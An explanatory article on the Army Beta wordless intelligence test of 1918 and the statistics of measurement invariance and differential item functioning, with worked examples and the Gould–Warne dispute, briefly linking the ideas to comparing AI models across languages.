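# Measurement invariance without words: the Army Beta, its successors, and AI tests across languages, images and prompt formats

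## What was the Army Beta, and what would it mean for it to measure the same ability in every language group?

The Army Beta was a group intelligence test that US Army psychologists developed in early 1918 for recruits who could not read English or did not speak it. Its questions used pictures, patterns, symbols and numbers instead of words. Psychologists call such a test nonverbal, or wordless, even if its instructions contain words. The Beta's designers wanted to give men who did badly on a written test a better chance to show what they could do. But a wordless test may not measure the same ability in people who speak different languages, because a picture can also be harder for one group than for another. Researchers who compare AI models face a similar problem when they translate a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for scoring models) or turn its text into images.

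After the United States declared war in April 1917, the army had only months to sort a huge number of new soldiers into suitable jobs. About 500,000 enlisted men in the American Expeditionary Forces were recent immigrants, from 46 nations, and 100,000 did not speak English (Library of Congress, *Enthusiastic Americanism*). Many men born in the United States could not read. A committee under the psychologist Robert Yerkes had a written group test ready by August 1917, and the army tried it in four camps that November and December (Yerkes, 1919, *Report of the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council*). The revised version, the Army Alpha, had eight parts, and most of them required reading. One item asked whether an apple grows on a shrub, a vine, a bush or a tree (Official ASVAB, *Army Alpha*), so a man who knew the answer could still miss the item because he could not read it.

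Psychologists already had puzzles for testing illiterate or foreign men one at a time but, as Brigham explains in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), they had no wordless test for groups. Brigham was one of the army psychologists. His book is racist, ranking nationalities and supposed races by their scores, but it describes in detail how the army gave the test. Early in 1918 the psychologists tried fifteen wordless subtests and kept seven.

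### Seven subtests and a silent demonstrator

The table draws on Brigham's description and the one in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019), a reassessment of the Beta a century later.

| Subtest | Task | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Trace a path through five mazes | 2 min |
| Cube Analysis | Count the cubes in 16 drawings, including cubes hidden from view | 2 min 30 s |
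| X-O Series | Continue 12 patterns of X's and O's | 1 min 45 s |
| Digit Symbol | Write the matching symbol under each of 90 digits, using a key | 2 min |
| Number Checking | Mark whether the two numbers in each of 50 pairs agree | 3 min |
| Picture Completion | Draw the missing part in each of 20 pictures | 3 min |
| Geometrical Construction | Show how two or three shapes fit together into a square | 2 min 30 s |

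The working time was less than 17 minutes. Three of the subtests (Cube Analysis, Digit Symbol and Number Checking) used written digits, so a man needed some familiarity with numerals but no English words.

An examiner stood on a platform in front of a large blackboard that showed small copies of the tasks. Beside the examiner stood a demonstrator, who never spoke and did on the board what the men would have to do on paper. For Picture Completion, the examiner pointed to a drawing of a hand with a finger missing and said, "Fix it." The demonstrator looked puzzled. The examiner pointed to the gap and repeated the command, and the demonstrator drew the finger. They did the same with a fish that had no eye. The demonstrator then completed the remaining samples, and the men turned to their own sheets. Orderlies walked the room to get idle men started. Brigham lists the only ten words and phrases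 the orderlies were allowed to use, including "Sure," "Same" and "Hurry up."

Testing conditions still varied. Warne and colleagues point out that proctors could give brief instructions and feedback in foreign languages; the army's report names Russian and Italian and allowed others. An Italian speaker might therefore get help that a Greek speaker in the same room did not. The rooms also differed between camps. Lollar, Hamilton and Woody, writing in The Military Psychologist (2026), describe a purpose-built testing building at Camp Greenleaf, Georgia, where psychologists could give the Alpha to about 200 men and the Beta to another 100 at the same time. In other camps men took the tests in mess halls and storage buildings, and some sat on the floor. Examiners told men taking the Alpha what the test was for and that nobody expected a perfect score, but told men taking the Beta only how to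 do each task.

The Army Beta was deliberately fast. Test-takers had three minutes for 20 pictures, or nine seconds each, and two minutes for 90 symbols, or little more than a second each. When Warne and colleagues gave the Beta to 205 American college students, fewer than half finished the Digit Symbol subtest. The pilot versions had allowed between 15 seconds and two minutes more for every subtest, and the test had proved too easy. Literate men who took both tests scored higher on the Beta than on the Alpha, which made the two sets of scores hard to compare. Worse, the Beta separated low scorers poorly, although it was intended for them. Shortening the time limits was the simplest way to make the test harder.

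Clerks added up the points, to a maximum of 118, and converted the total to a letter grade from A down to D-.

### Who took the test, and what the army did with the grades

Camps usually decided who could read by asking whether a man could understand a newspaper and write a letter home. Some also required a minimum number of years at school, which varied from camp to camp. Men who met the standard took the Alpha, and the rest took the Beta. Examiners were supposed to send men with very low Alpha scores on to the Beta, and men with very low Beta scores to an individual examination, but camps often lacked the staff and space to do this.

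Warne and colleagues report that 483,469 men took the Beta between April 28, 1918 and January 31, 1919, about 30 percent of the draftees tested in 1918. About a fifth of these men had also taken the Alpha. Brigham gives a smaller count, 386,196 of 1,552,256 men, or 24.9 percent, and warns against reading that share as an illiteracy rate. The men who took the Beta included English speakers who could not read, foreigners who read well in their own language, men of very low ability, and men sent to the wrong room by mistake.

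Warne and colleagues estimate from the army's data that 60 to 65 percent of the men who took the Beta were born in the United States. Men who had arrived within the previous five years made up only 10 to 12 percent, and some of those probably spoke English. About a third of all foreign-born draftees knew English well enough to take the Alpha. The typical Beta taker was therefore an American who spoke English but read it badly or not at all. This matters for any comparison between language groups. It also matters that Brigham's tables sort the foreign-born by country of birth and years in the United States, which are only rough guides to the language a man spoke.

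Officers received the grades and used them as they saw fit. Some ignored them, and others spread high and low scorers evenly so that no company was much weaker than the rest. Yerkes also lists picking candidates for officer training, grouping recruits who learned at a similar speed, and identifying men who seemed unsuited to ordinary duty. Between late April and the end of November 1918, examiners reported 7,749 men for discharge and recommended 9,871 for labor battalions and 9,432 for development battalions, which gave weaker recruits preliminary training. Each figure is between 0.5 and 0.7 percent of the men examined in the whole testing program, including the Alpha. Warne and colleagues give almost identical percentages for men actually discharged or reassigned, but the match is so close that their percentages may well describe recommendations instead. Either way, the scores changed little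 for most men, and the army rejected nobody on a test score alone.

People went on using the scores outside the army. Yerkes and others on the committee held eugenic and racially biased assumptions, as The Military Psychologist notes, and Brigham used the results in his book to argue about immigration. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that participants in the debates before the Immigration Restriction Act of 1924 frequently cited the army data. Other scholars dispute his account of the data's influence. Nobody disputes that people compared national groups by their average scores, and such a comparison is sound only if the test works the same way in each group.

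### One picture and two recruits

One of the twenty drawings in Picture Completion shows tennis without a net, and a man earned the point by drawing the net in. The psychologists used the answer as evidence of a general ability that they could not observe directly. This is now called a latent ability and is usually written as θ (theta). A single question or task, such as the tennis drawing, is called an item.

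An item's difficulty, written *b*, is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly, leaving lucky guesses aside. A man whose ability is above *b* will probably succeed. The army psychologists had a similar idea of difficulty, though not this formula. They deliberately made the mazes easy so that everyone would get started, and only 19 of the 1,047 men in an experimental group scored zero on them.

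Frank and Pietro are two imaginary recruits with exactly equal latent ability. Frank grew up in Ohio speaking English and never learned to read, while Pietro grew up in Calabria speaking Italian. They would spot a missing mouth on a face equally often, but if Pietro has never seen a tennis court, he may do worse than Frank on the drawing without the net. The item then shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Analysts call the baseline group, here the English speakers, the reference group, and the group they compare with it, here the Italian speakers, the focal group.

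Language need not be the cause. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* gives the example of a verbal analogy that mentions the football player Joe Montana. More women than men might answer it incorrectly because they do not know the name, whatever their verbal ability.

The other reason a group may do worse on an item is that its members have less of the ability, on average, at the time of the test. This is called impact. As *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* explains, two groups can differ in ability while every item remains equally difficult for both. The term applies whatever caused the difference, which could be schooling, health or how people ended up in the groups.

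We cannot tell impact from DIF by the average score alone. Suppose ability has only two levels, lower and higher, and half of the English speakers are at each level. On the tennis drawing, 40 percent of English speakers at the lower level succeed and 80 percent of those at the higher level do, so the English speakers' average is 60 percent. The Italian speakers' average depends both on how many of them are at each level and on how often those at each level succeed.

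| What is going on | Italian speakers at the lower and higher levels | Their success rate at each level | Italian speakers' average | English speakers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact only | 75% and 25% | 40% and 80% | 50% | 60% |
| DIF only | 50% and 50% | 30% and 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Impact and DIF in opposite directions | 25% and 75% | 30% and 70% | 60% | 60% |

An army clerk looking at the averages would see the same ten-point gap whether it came entirely from impact or entirely from DIF. The difference appears when we compare Frank and Pietro at the same lower level. Under impact alone, each has a 40 percent chance, while under DIF alone, Frank has 40 percent and Pietro 30. A lower group average therefore doesn't prove that the item is biased or that the group is less able. Equal averages don't prove that the item is fair, either. In the bottom row, the Italian speakers are the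 abler group, but the item is biased against them and the two effects cancel.

The way the army assigned men to the Beta made some impact likely. English speakers took it because they could not read or had done badly on the Alpha, while an Italian speaker could be sent to it simply because he knew no English, even if he read Italian well. So even if the two populations were equal in ability, the Italians who took the Beta could have been more able on average than the English speakers who took it.

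The general property at stake is measurement invariance: a test relates to the latent ability in the same way in every group. The psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh gave it a formal definition, which *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* sets out. With θ for ability, it reads:

P(answers | θ, group) = P(answers | θ)

The vertical bar means "given." Once we know a man's ability, learning which group he belongs to should not change our prediction of his answers. According to *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*, group membership may be related to the latent trait, here ability, but may not influence the answers by any other route. Pietro's unfamiliarity with tennis is such a route. When the equation fails for an item, that item has DIF.

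### Does it measure anything, the same thing, and on the same scale?

Arguments about the Beta tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

The most basic question is whether the test measures anything. A man who scores zero may lack the ability, or he may not have understood the pantomimed instructions. The army psychologists knew they could not tell which from the score alone, and this was one reason for the individual examinations. If most scores had reflected confusion, the grades would have been nearly worthless for everyone. Gould thought they were close to worthless, while Warne and colleagues argue that the test did measure intelligence. The evidence is usually correlations between subtests, which show whether men who did well on one also did well on the others, and correlations between test scores and performance on other tests or at school.

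A test can pass that check and still measure different things in different groups. For a man used to writing, Digit Symbol mostly tests how quickly and accurately he can work with a key. Warne and colleagues quote a letter from a former examiner who remembered Beta takers who had never held a pencil before. For them, the same sheet may have been largely a test of how fast they could learn to draw small marks. Many of these men must have been native English speakers, so this was not simply a difference between language groups. But a similar difference could exist between language groups, and then a score of 60 would reflect one mixture of skills among English speakers and another among Italian speakers. *Measurement invariance across chronic conditions*, a review of health questionnaires, makes the general point that without invariance it may be doubtful whether an instrument measures the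 same construct in each group.

Even if the Beta measures the same ability in Frank's group and in Pietro's, the two groups' scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose Italian speakers need a few extra seconds to work out what the demonstrator wants. With time limits as short as 1 minute 45 seconds, the delay lowers their scores, say by three points each. The test still ranks the Italian speakers correctly among themselves. Its correlations with schooling or any other test within their group also stay the same, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change a correlation. But an Italian speaker with 57 points is now as able as an English speaker with 60, so comparing the two groups' averages underrates the Italian speakers by three points.

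*Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* lists the corresponding psychometric requirements in order of strictness. Configural invariance means that the same subtests cluster together in each group, as they should if they reflect the same ability. Metric invariance adds that a given rise in ability raises each subtest score by the same amount in both groups. Scalar invariance adds that people of equal ability have equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to. The lost three points violate this last requirement. A fair comparison of group averages needs all three kinds of invariance.

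Even strong correlations within each language group cannot rule out that the Beta put one group at a constant disadvantage. Detecting this would require comparing the answers of English speakers and Italian speakers of equal ability, but for most of these men the only available measure of ability was the test itself.

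## How can one tell whether an item works differently for two groups?

Most methods for finding differential item functioning (DIF) compare people from the two groups who did about equally well on the whole test, and check whether one group still does worse on a particular item. A formula for how the chance of a correct answer depends on ability helps show what such a comparison can find.

### From ability to a correct answer

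Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and a few properties of the item. The simplest is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, which uses only the item's difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

As before, θ is ability and *b* is difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is σ(0), or 50 percent. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A man one logit above the item's difficulty has a 73 percent chance of success, and a man two logits above it has an 88 percent chance.

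The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

If *a* is 2, a man one logit above the item's difficulty has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly, and a man one logit below it has a 12 percent chance. If *a* is 0.5, their chances are 62 and 38 percent, so their answers are much weaker evidence of which man is abler.

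The three-parameter model allows for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Here *c* is the chance that someone of very low ability gets the item right. For a drawing with a missing part, *c* is close to zero. In Number Checking, where a man only had to mark whether two numbers agreed, it would be about 0.5. A man whose ability equals *b* would succeed on such an item 75 percent of the time, which is why the definition of difficulty excludes lucky guesses.

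An item has DIF if any of these parameters differs between the two groups. If only *b* differs, the DIF is uniform. Suppose the tennis drawing has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 for English speakers and 0.6 for Italian speakers. If Frank and Pietro both have an ability of 0, Frank has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly and Pietro has a 35 percent chance. If both have an ability of 3, their chances are 95 and 92 percent. The gap in percentage points shrinks as the item becomes easy for both men, but the gap in logits is 0.6 at every ability.

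If *a* differs, the DIF is non-uniform, and the size of the gap depends on ability. Derek Briggs, in the online textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning*, plots an item with a difficulty of 0 in both groups but a discrimination of 1.5 in the reference group and 0.6 in the focal group. Among people two logits below average, 5 percent of the reference group and 23 percent of the focal group succeed. Two logits above average, the figures are 95 and 77 percent. The item favors the focal group among weak test-takers and the reference group among strong ones, so the two gaps could cancel out in an average over everyone. In other items, the curves may cross only outside the range of ability that matters in practice, as Wallin and Huang (2026) note in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of detection methods.

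### Matching people by their scores

The Mantel–Haenszel method compares two groups' performance on an item without fitting an IRT model. The analyst sorts people into strata by total score, compares the two groups' odds of answering the item correctly within each stratum, and uses a weighted average to combine the results into a single odds ratio. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel introduced the method in 1959 for medical statistics, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) described its use on test items at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization.

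Take an item that 2,000 people in each group have answered, and for simplicity use only two strata.

| Stratum | Reference group: correct / wrong | Focal group: correct / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 400 / 600 | 250 / 750 | 2.00 |
| High scorers | 800 / 200 | 640 / 360 | 2.25 |

Among low scorers, the odds of success are 400 to 600 in the reference group and 250 to 750 in the focal group, so the reference group's odds are twice as high. To get the common odds ratio, α, multiply the reference group's correct answers by the focal group's wrong answers in each stratum, divide by the number of people in the stratum, and add up the results. Then do the same with the reference group's wrong answers and the focal group's correct ones, and divide the first sum by the second:

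α = (400 × 750/2,000 + 800 × 360/2,000) ÷ (600 × 250/2,000 + 200 × 640/2,000) = 294 ÷ 139 ≈ 2.12

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no uniform DIF. ETS converts the ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α) ≈ −1.76

The minus sign means the item is harder for the focal group. ETS also expresses DIF in percentage points, using a method called standardization, which Dorans and Holland (1992) describe in *DIF Detection and Description*. The gap here is 15 points among low scorers and 16 among high scorers, or 15.5 on average.

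ETS sorts items into three classes according to the size of delta, ignoring its sign, and how certain the estimate is. Class A (negligible DIF) contains items whose delta is smaller than 1 or not significantly different from zero. Class C (large DIF) contains items whose delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items fall into class B. In the example, delta is −1.76 with a standard error of about 0.17, so its size is more than four standard errors above 1, and the item belongs in class C. If only a tenth as many people had taken the test, with the same percentages correct, delta would still be −1.76, but its standard error would be 0.53. Its size would then be only 1.4 standard errors above 1, short of the 1.645 that the rule requires, and the item would fall into class B.

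A small study can therefore report no class C items even if some items have large DIF. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the class C rule often had low detection rates even with large samples.

If we could sort recruits by their true ability, the method would also distinguish the cases in the earlier table of English and Italian speakers. Where the ten-point gap came entirely from impact, the odds ratio would be exactly 1, because the two groups had the same chance of success at each level. Where it came entirely from DIF, the odds ratio would be about 1.6 and delta about −1.1. With a thousand people from each group at each level, that would put the item in class B.

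In practice analysts match people by score, which is an imperfect guide to ability. Suppose English speakers are abler on average. If an English speaker and an Italian speaker both score 12, the Italian speaker is somewhat more likely to have been lucky, and so to be a little less able. Wallin and Huang explain that this does no harm if all the items are fair and follow the Rasch model, because the total score then contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. If items differ in discrimination, however, impact can make a fair item look as if it has DIF. This risk may often be small. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organization ACT, describes a simulation in which none of the factors varied (item discrimination, ability, test length and sample size) produced false alarms at an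 unexpected rate.

### Three nested regressions

Mantel–Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF because it combines all the strata into one odds ratio. Logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of a correct answer, can test for both kinds. The analyst fits three models to each item, each of which adds a term to the one before:

Model 1: logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × score

Model 2: logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group

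Model 3: logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The variable "group" is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If Model 2 fits the answers significantly better than Model 1, group membership helps predict the answers even among people with the same score, which indicates uniform DIF. If Model 3 fits better than Model 2, the effect of group membership changes with the score, and the DIF is non-uniform.

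Briggs applies the method to a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male test-takers. On question 20, 16 percent of the female test-takers and 28 percent of the male test-takers answered correctly. Adding gender to the model reduced its deviance, a measure of misfit, by 18.5 points. If the question had no DIF, a drop this large or larger would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. Adding the interaction between gender and score reduced the deviance by only 0.002, so the question shows uniform DIF but no sign of non-uniform DIF. Its Mantel–Haenszel delta is −1.45, just inside class B. In the worked example above, chance could easily explain the difference between the odds ratios of 2.00 and 2.25, so Model 3 would add little there too.

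The score in these models can leave out the item under study. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues match test-takers by their score on all the other items, so the item doesn't influence its own comparison. Leaving the item out doesn't help if several of the other items also have DIF.

### Putting difficulties on one scale

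One can also estimate each item's difficulty separately in the two groups and compare the results. But an IRT scale has no natural zero, so software usually sets the average ability in each analysis to zero. If Italian speakers are 0.5 logits less able on average than English speakers, every item will then look 0.5 logits harder for the Italian speakers, and this impact can be mistaken for DIF.

Analysts deal with this by choosing anchor items, which they assume to be equally difficult for both groups. Suppose the face without a mouth appears 0.5 logits harder for Italian speakers and the tennis drawing 1.1 logits harder. If the face is the anchor, its 0.5 logits must reflect a difference in ability. Subtracting them from the tennis drawing's 1.1 leaves 0.6 logits of DIF. To check whether this could be chance, the analyst divides the remaining difference by its standard error. A note on the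 Rasch model, *DIF detection*, gives the formula:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties in the two groups on the common scale, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. If the difficulties differ by 0.6 and both standard errors are 0.15, z is about 2.8, above the usual limit of 1.96. In the two-parameter model, analysts also compare discriminations, and the anchors must then have the same discrimination in both groups.

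### Comparing whole subtests

Factor analysis can answer the same question for whole subtests such as Maze or Digit Symbol. It treats each subtest score as a straight-line function of ability:

subtest score = τ + λθ + error

The loading, λ, is how many points the score rises with each unit of ability. The intercept, τ, is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero. The three levels of invariance introduced earlier correspond to increasingly strict assumptions about these numbers, and each level permits more kinds of comparison than the one before.

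| Level | What is the same in both groups | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests reflect which ability | The general structure of the test, but no amounts |
| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | Differences in ability within each group, and how ability changes with something else, such as years of school |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | The groups' average abilities |

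In multi-group factor analysis, the analyst fits the model to both groups at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then with equal loadings, and finally with equal intercepts too. If the model fits much worse after either constraint is added, that level of invariance fails. Under a common rule, the analyst accepts the stricter model if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.01.

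In item response theory, discrimination corresponds closely to the loading and difficulty to the intercept. Loadings that differ between groups therefore resemble non-uniform DIF, and intercepts that differ resemble uniform DIF. If only a few subtests fail, analysts often let those differ between groups and use the others to keep the groups on one scale, an approach called partial invariance.

### How much DIF is a lot?

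With enough test-takers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so analysts also use cut-offs for the size of the difference. These are the usual cut-offs and the revisions that Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) propose in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*.

| Measure of DIF | Moderate from | Large from |
|---|---|---|
| ETS delta, ignoring the sign | 1.0 | 1.5 |
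| Odds ratio | 1.53 | 1.89 |
| Shift in difficulty, in logits, if *a* = 1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Standardized gap in percentage points | 5 | 10 |
| Increase in R², usual cut-offs | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Increase in R², proposed for uniform DIF | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Increase in R², proposed for non-uniform DIF | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The first three rows express the same effect in different units. If half of the reference group answers an item correctly, DIF is moderate when only 39 percent of equally able people in the focal group do, and large when only 35 percent do. Users of the Rasch model often round the threshold for moderate DIF to half a logit. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* uses this rule but gives 0.43 logits as the closer match to ETS class B.

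The R² in the table measures how well a logistic regression predicts the answers, from 0 to 1, and its increase shows how much the group terms improve the prediction. Cichrová and colleagues tested the cut-offs in 1,008 simulated settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. They had built the DIF into the data, so they knew each item's correct class. The usual R² cut-offs correctly classified only 27 percent of items with uniform DIF and 9 percent of those with non-uniform DIF, mostly making the DIF look too small. The proposed cut-offs raised these figures to 63 and 42 percent. A study that used the usual cut-offs and reported negligible DIF may therefore have overlooked moderate or large DIF.

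In real data, the choice of measure can greatly change the conclusion. Cichrová and colleagues analyzed a 2022 health survey of about 180,000 adolescents, who reported how often they had eight complaints such as headaches and low mood. Among adolescents with an average overall score, the chance of reporting difficulty sleeping was 83 percent for 15-year-olds and 70 percent for 11-year-olds. By the usual cut-offs, this DIF was large on delta, moderate on the standardized gap and negligible on R². The measures still did not all agree under the proposed cut-offs.

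### A shift that no internal method can detect

All these methods find items that behave differently from the rest of the test. None of them can find a disadvantage that affects every item equally. Suppose the silent demonstration confuses Italian speakers, and every item on the test is harder for them by the same amount, δ. Under the Rasch model, an Italian speaker's chance of answering correctly is:

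σ(θ − b − δ) = σ((θ − δ) − b)

The two sides are equal because adding δ to the item's difficulty has the same effect as subtracting it from the person's ability. The right-hand side is also the chance that an English speaker whose ability is lower by δ answers correctly. If Frank and Pietro both have an ability of 1 and δ is 0.6, Frank has a 73 percent chance of answering an item with a difficulty of 0 correctly, and Pietro has a 60 percent chance. On an item with a difficulty of 1, their chances are 50 and 35 percent. An English speaker with an ability of 0.4 has the same chance as Pietro on every item in the test.

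If a test were unfair to Italian speakers throughout, their answers would look just like those of a less able group who took a fair test. More data would not help, because both explanations predict that the same percentage of people will give each possible pattern of answers.

In a Mantel–Haenszel analysis, Pietro's lower total puts him in a stratum with English speakers who are less able than he is. He does as well as they do on each item, so the odds ratio is about 1. Logistic regression misses the disadvantage for the same reason. In a comparison of difficulties, every item is harder by δ for Pietro's group, so subtracting the anchor's difference leaves zero everywhere. In factor analysis, the groups will appear to have equal intercepts and different average abilities if the disadvantage lowers each subtest score in proportion to its loading. The three points that the Italian speakers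 lost in the earlier example would go undetected if they were spread over the subtests in this way.

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a two-parameter model in which each item has the same discrimination in both groups, but any item may differ in difficulty. It shows that with at least three items and very large groups, the answers determine everything except one number, the common shift. We can therefore learn from the answers alone that the tennis drawing is 0.6 logits harder for Italian speakers relative to the face without a mouth, but not whether the tennis drawing is too hard for them, the face is too easy, or both.

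Finding no DIF therefore means only that the gap between the groups is about the same on every item. That gap could come from a real difference in ability, a disadvantage that affects the whole test, or both. This is a particular worry for a test like the Army Beta, because unclear instructions, short time limits and unfamiliarity with pencils could each affect many items at once.

### Why choosing anchors is circular

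To test whether an item is fair, we must compare people of equal ability from the two groups, but we need fair items to identify those people. One item that we knew for certain was fair would solve this problem, because any gap between the groups on it would have to come from ability.

Wallin and Huang use a test of five items to show what happens when the analyst chooses the wrong anchor. Three items are fair, and the other two are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. Suppose the analyst uses the fifth item as the anchor.

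| | Items 1–3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Focal group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True situation | Fair | 0.6 easier | 0.8 easier | Correct |
| With item 5 as the anchor | 0.8 harder | 0.2 harder | Fair | 0.8 too high |

The fair items now seem biased against the focal group, the most biased item seems fair, and the focal group seems more able than it is. Both versions fit the answers equally well, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

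The usual remedy is purification. The analyst matches people on their scores across all the items, flags the items that show DIF, removes them from the matching score and tests every item again. The analyst repeats this until the same items are flagged twice in a row. Whether it works depends on how many items were fair to begin with.

If five of 20 drawings are 0.8 logits harder for Italian speakers, the true average shift is 0.2 logits. An analyst who starts by assuming that the drawings are equally hard for both groups on average will therefore find the five unfair drawings 0.6 logits too hard and the 15 fair ones 0.2 too easy. With a half-logit limit, the analyst removes the right five, and the other 15 show no difference in the next round. If 15 of the drawings are unfair instead, the average shift is 0.6, so the unfair drawings seem only 0.2 logits too hard, while the five fair ones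 seem 0.6 too easy. The analyst then removes the fair drawings, and the process settles on a set of anchors that are all unfair.

Purification does not always help, even when most items are fair. Zwick concluded that it improves detection when most of the DIF favors one group, but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between the groups. Zwick still recommended purification for a test about which nothing is known.

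Newer methods don't require a chosen set of anchors, but they need another assumption instead. Chen and colleagues choose the common shift that minimizes the total DIF across all items. In a Rasch model, this means treating the median item as fair. In the five-item example, the shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the median is zero and the method gives the right answer. If three of the five items had been 0.8 logits easier for the focal group, the median would have been 0.8, and the two fair items would have seemed biased.

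The method is certain to work in the Rasch case if more than half of the items are fair. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a sensible assumption in educational testing, where the aim is to find a few bad questions that experts can revise or remove. The assumption is much less safe when the suspected problem is in the instructions or the time limit, because we then have no reason to expect that most items are unaffected.

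### Evidence from outside the test

To detect a disadvantage that runs through a whole test, we need information from outside the test, such as later performance. Dorans (2013), in *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*, reviews methods for checking whether scores predict an outside criterion, such as college performance, in different groups. For army recruits, the criterion might be success in training. If Italian speakers who scored 57 later did as well as English speakers who scored 60, that would suggest the test had underrated the Italian speakers.

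A gap in later performance needs to be interpreted as carefully as a gap in test scores, because the criterion may be biased in the same direction as the test. An English-speaking sergeant, for example, might underrate Italian recruits for the same reason the test did, because they had trouble following instructions. Luck in the scores can also produce a gap in later performance when the test is fair. If one group is less able on average, its members tend to do a little worse later than members of the other group with the same score.

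An experiment can give a clearer answer about one cause. Suppose examiners had chosen half of the Italian speakers at random to hear the instructions in Italian. The two halves would have had the same ability on average, so any difference between their scores would have shown how many points were lost because of the silent demonstration. This works even if the loss is the same on every item. It would not have measured the effects of other causes, such as pictures of unfamiliar objects, because those would have affected both halves equally.

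### Why DIF is not yet proof of bias

Even with sound anchors, a good item can show DIF, sometimes by chance. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a test of 20 fair drawings will produce one false alarm on average. The ACT report warns that when only about 5 percent of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false alarms. Zeinfeld and colleagues, who compared chatbots with human students, checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots' answers with those of randomly chosen students. They repeated this analysis 50 times for each test. If an item often showed DIF between two sets of students, a flag on it was unreliable.

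A poorly fitting model can also create apparent DIF. Wallin and Huang describe an analysis of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The researchers replaced the usual symmetrical curve with one that could rise more steeply on one side than on the other, and some of the apparent DIF between countries shrank.

DIF can also be real without being unfair. In the health survey, 15-year-olds reported more trouble sleeping than 11-year-olds with the same overall score. They may have misunderstood the question, or they may have slept worse. The survey is meant to cover sleep, so removing the question would make it a poorer measure of health. Cichrová and colleagues therefore advise analysts to ask whether the additional trait behind the DIF is part of what the test should measure. If it is, keeping the item may be reasonable, but otherwise the item should be removed.

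Knowledge of tennis is not part of the general ability that the Beta was supposed to measure, so DIF on the drawing without a net would be good evidence of bias if unfamiliarity with tennis caused it. The statistics cannot identify the cause. Wallin and Huang recommend having experts review the content of such items and asking test-takers how they understood them. For this item, an examiner could ask the Italian speakers who missed the net what they thought the picture showed.

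## Did the Army Beta measure the same ability in English speakers and in others?

The published evidence shows that the Beta measured something real in men who knew English, but it does not show whether the test worked the same way in men who did not. The best-known dispute about the test is over whether it measured intelligence at all. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that it did not. Warne and colleagues replied in 2019 that it did, and some of their evidence also bears on language.

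### Gould's case against the test

Gould thought the Beta's content and the way the army gave it made the scores meaningless. He wrote that Picture Completion had "blatant cultural biases" and gave as examples the pig without a tail, the crab without a leg, the bowling ball, the tennis net and the playing card with a missing diamond. A phonograph without its horn had stumped his own students. He also objected to the written numbers in three subtests.

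Gould called the conditions "Draconian" and suspected that the pantomimed instructions had left most men confused or terrified. As evidence, he pointed to the men who scored zero on a subtest. He also thought the pace was absurd. When he gave the Beta to 53 Harvard undergraduates, only 12 finished Digit Symbol and 18 finished Number Checking. He quoted Edwin Boring, one of the army psychologists, who had come to think it "preposterous" that the test measured intelligence.

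Warne and colleagues acknowledge that they began with a favorable view of the army psychologists and an unfavorable view of Gould's book. To limit the effect of this bias, they published a plan for analyzing their own student data after collecting the data but before analyzing them. The plan did not cover their reanalysis of the army's figures. Gould was just as open about his motives, writing that strong feelings about social justice had led him to write the book.

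### Pictures, numbers and speed

Gould never explained why his examples would be hard for illiterate or foreign men, as Warne and colleagues point out. Americans in rural areas were twice as likely to be illiterate as those in cities, so many Beta takers must have known what a pig looks like. This is a good answer for the pig but not for the tennis net. Warne and colleagues also argue that we can't judge an item by its subject, because any task that takes mental effort measures intelligence to some degree. Even if that is true, an item can still have DIF, as the tennis drawing may have for Frank and Pietro. Warne and colleagues themselves say that Picture Completion, which supplied 20 of the 118 points, requires more cultural knowledge than many of the other subtests.

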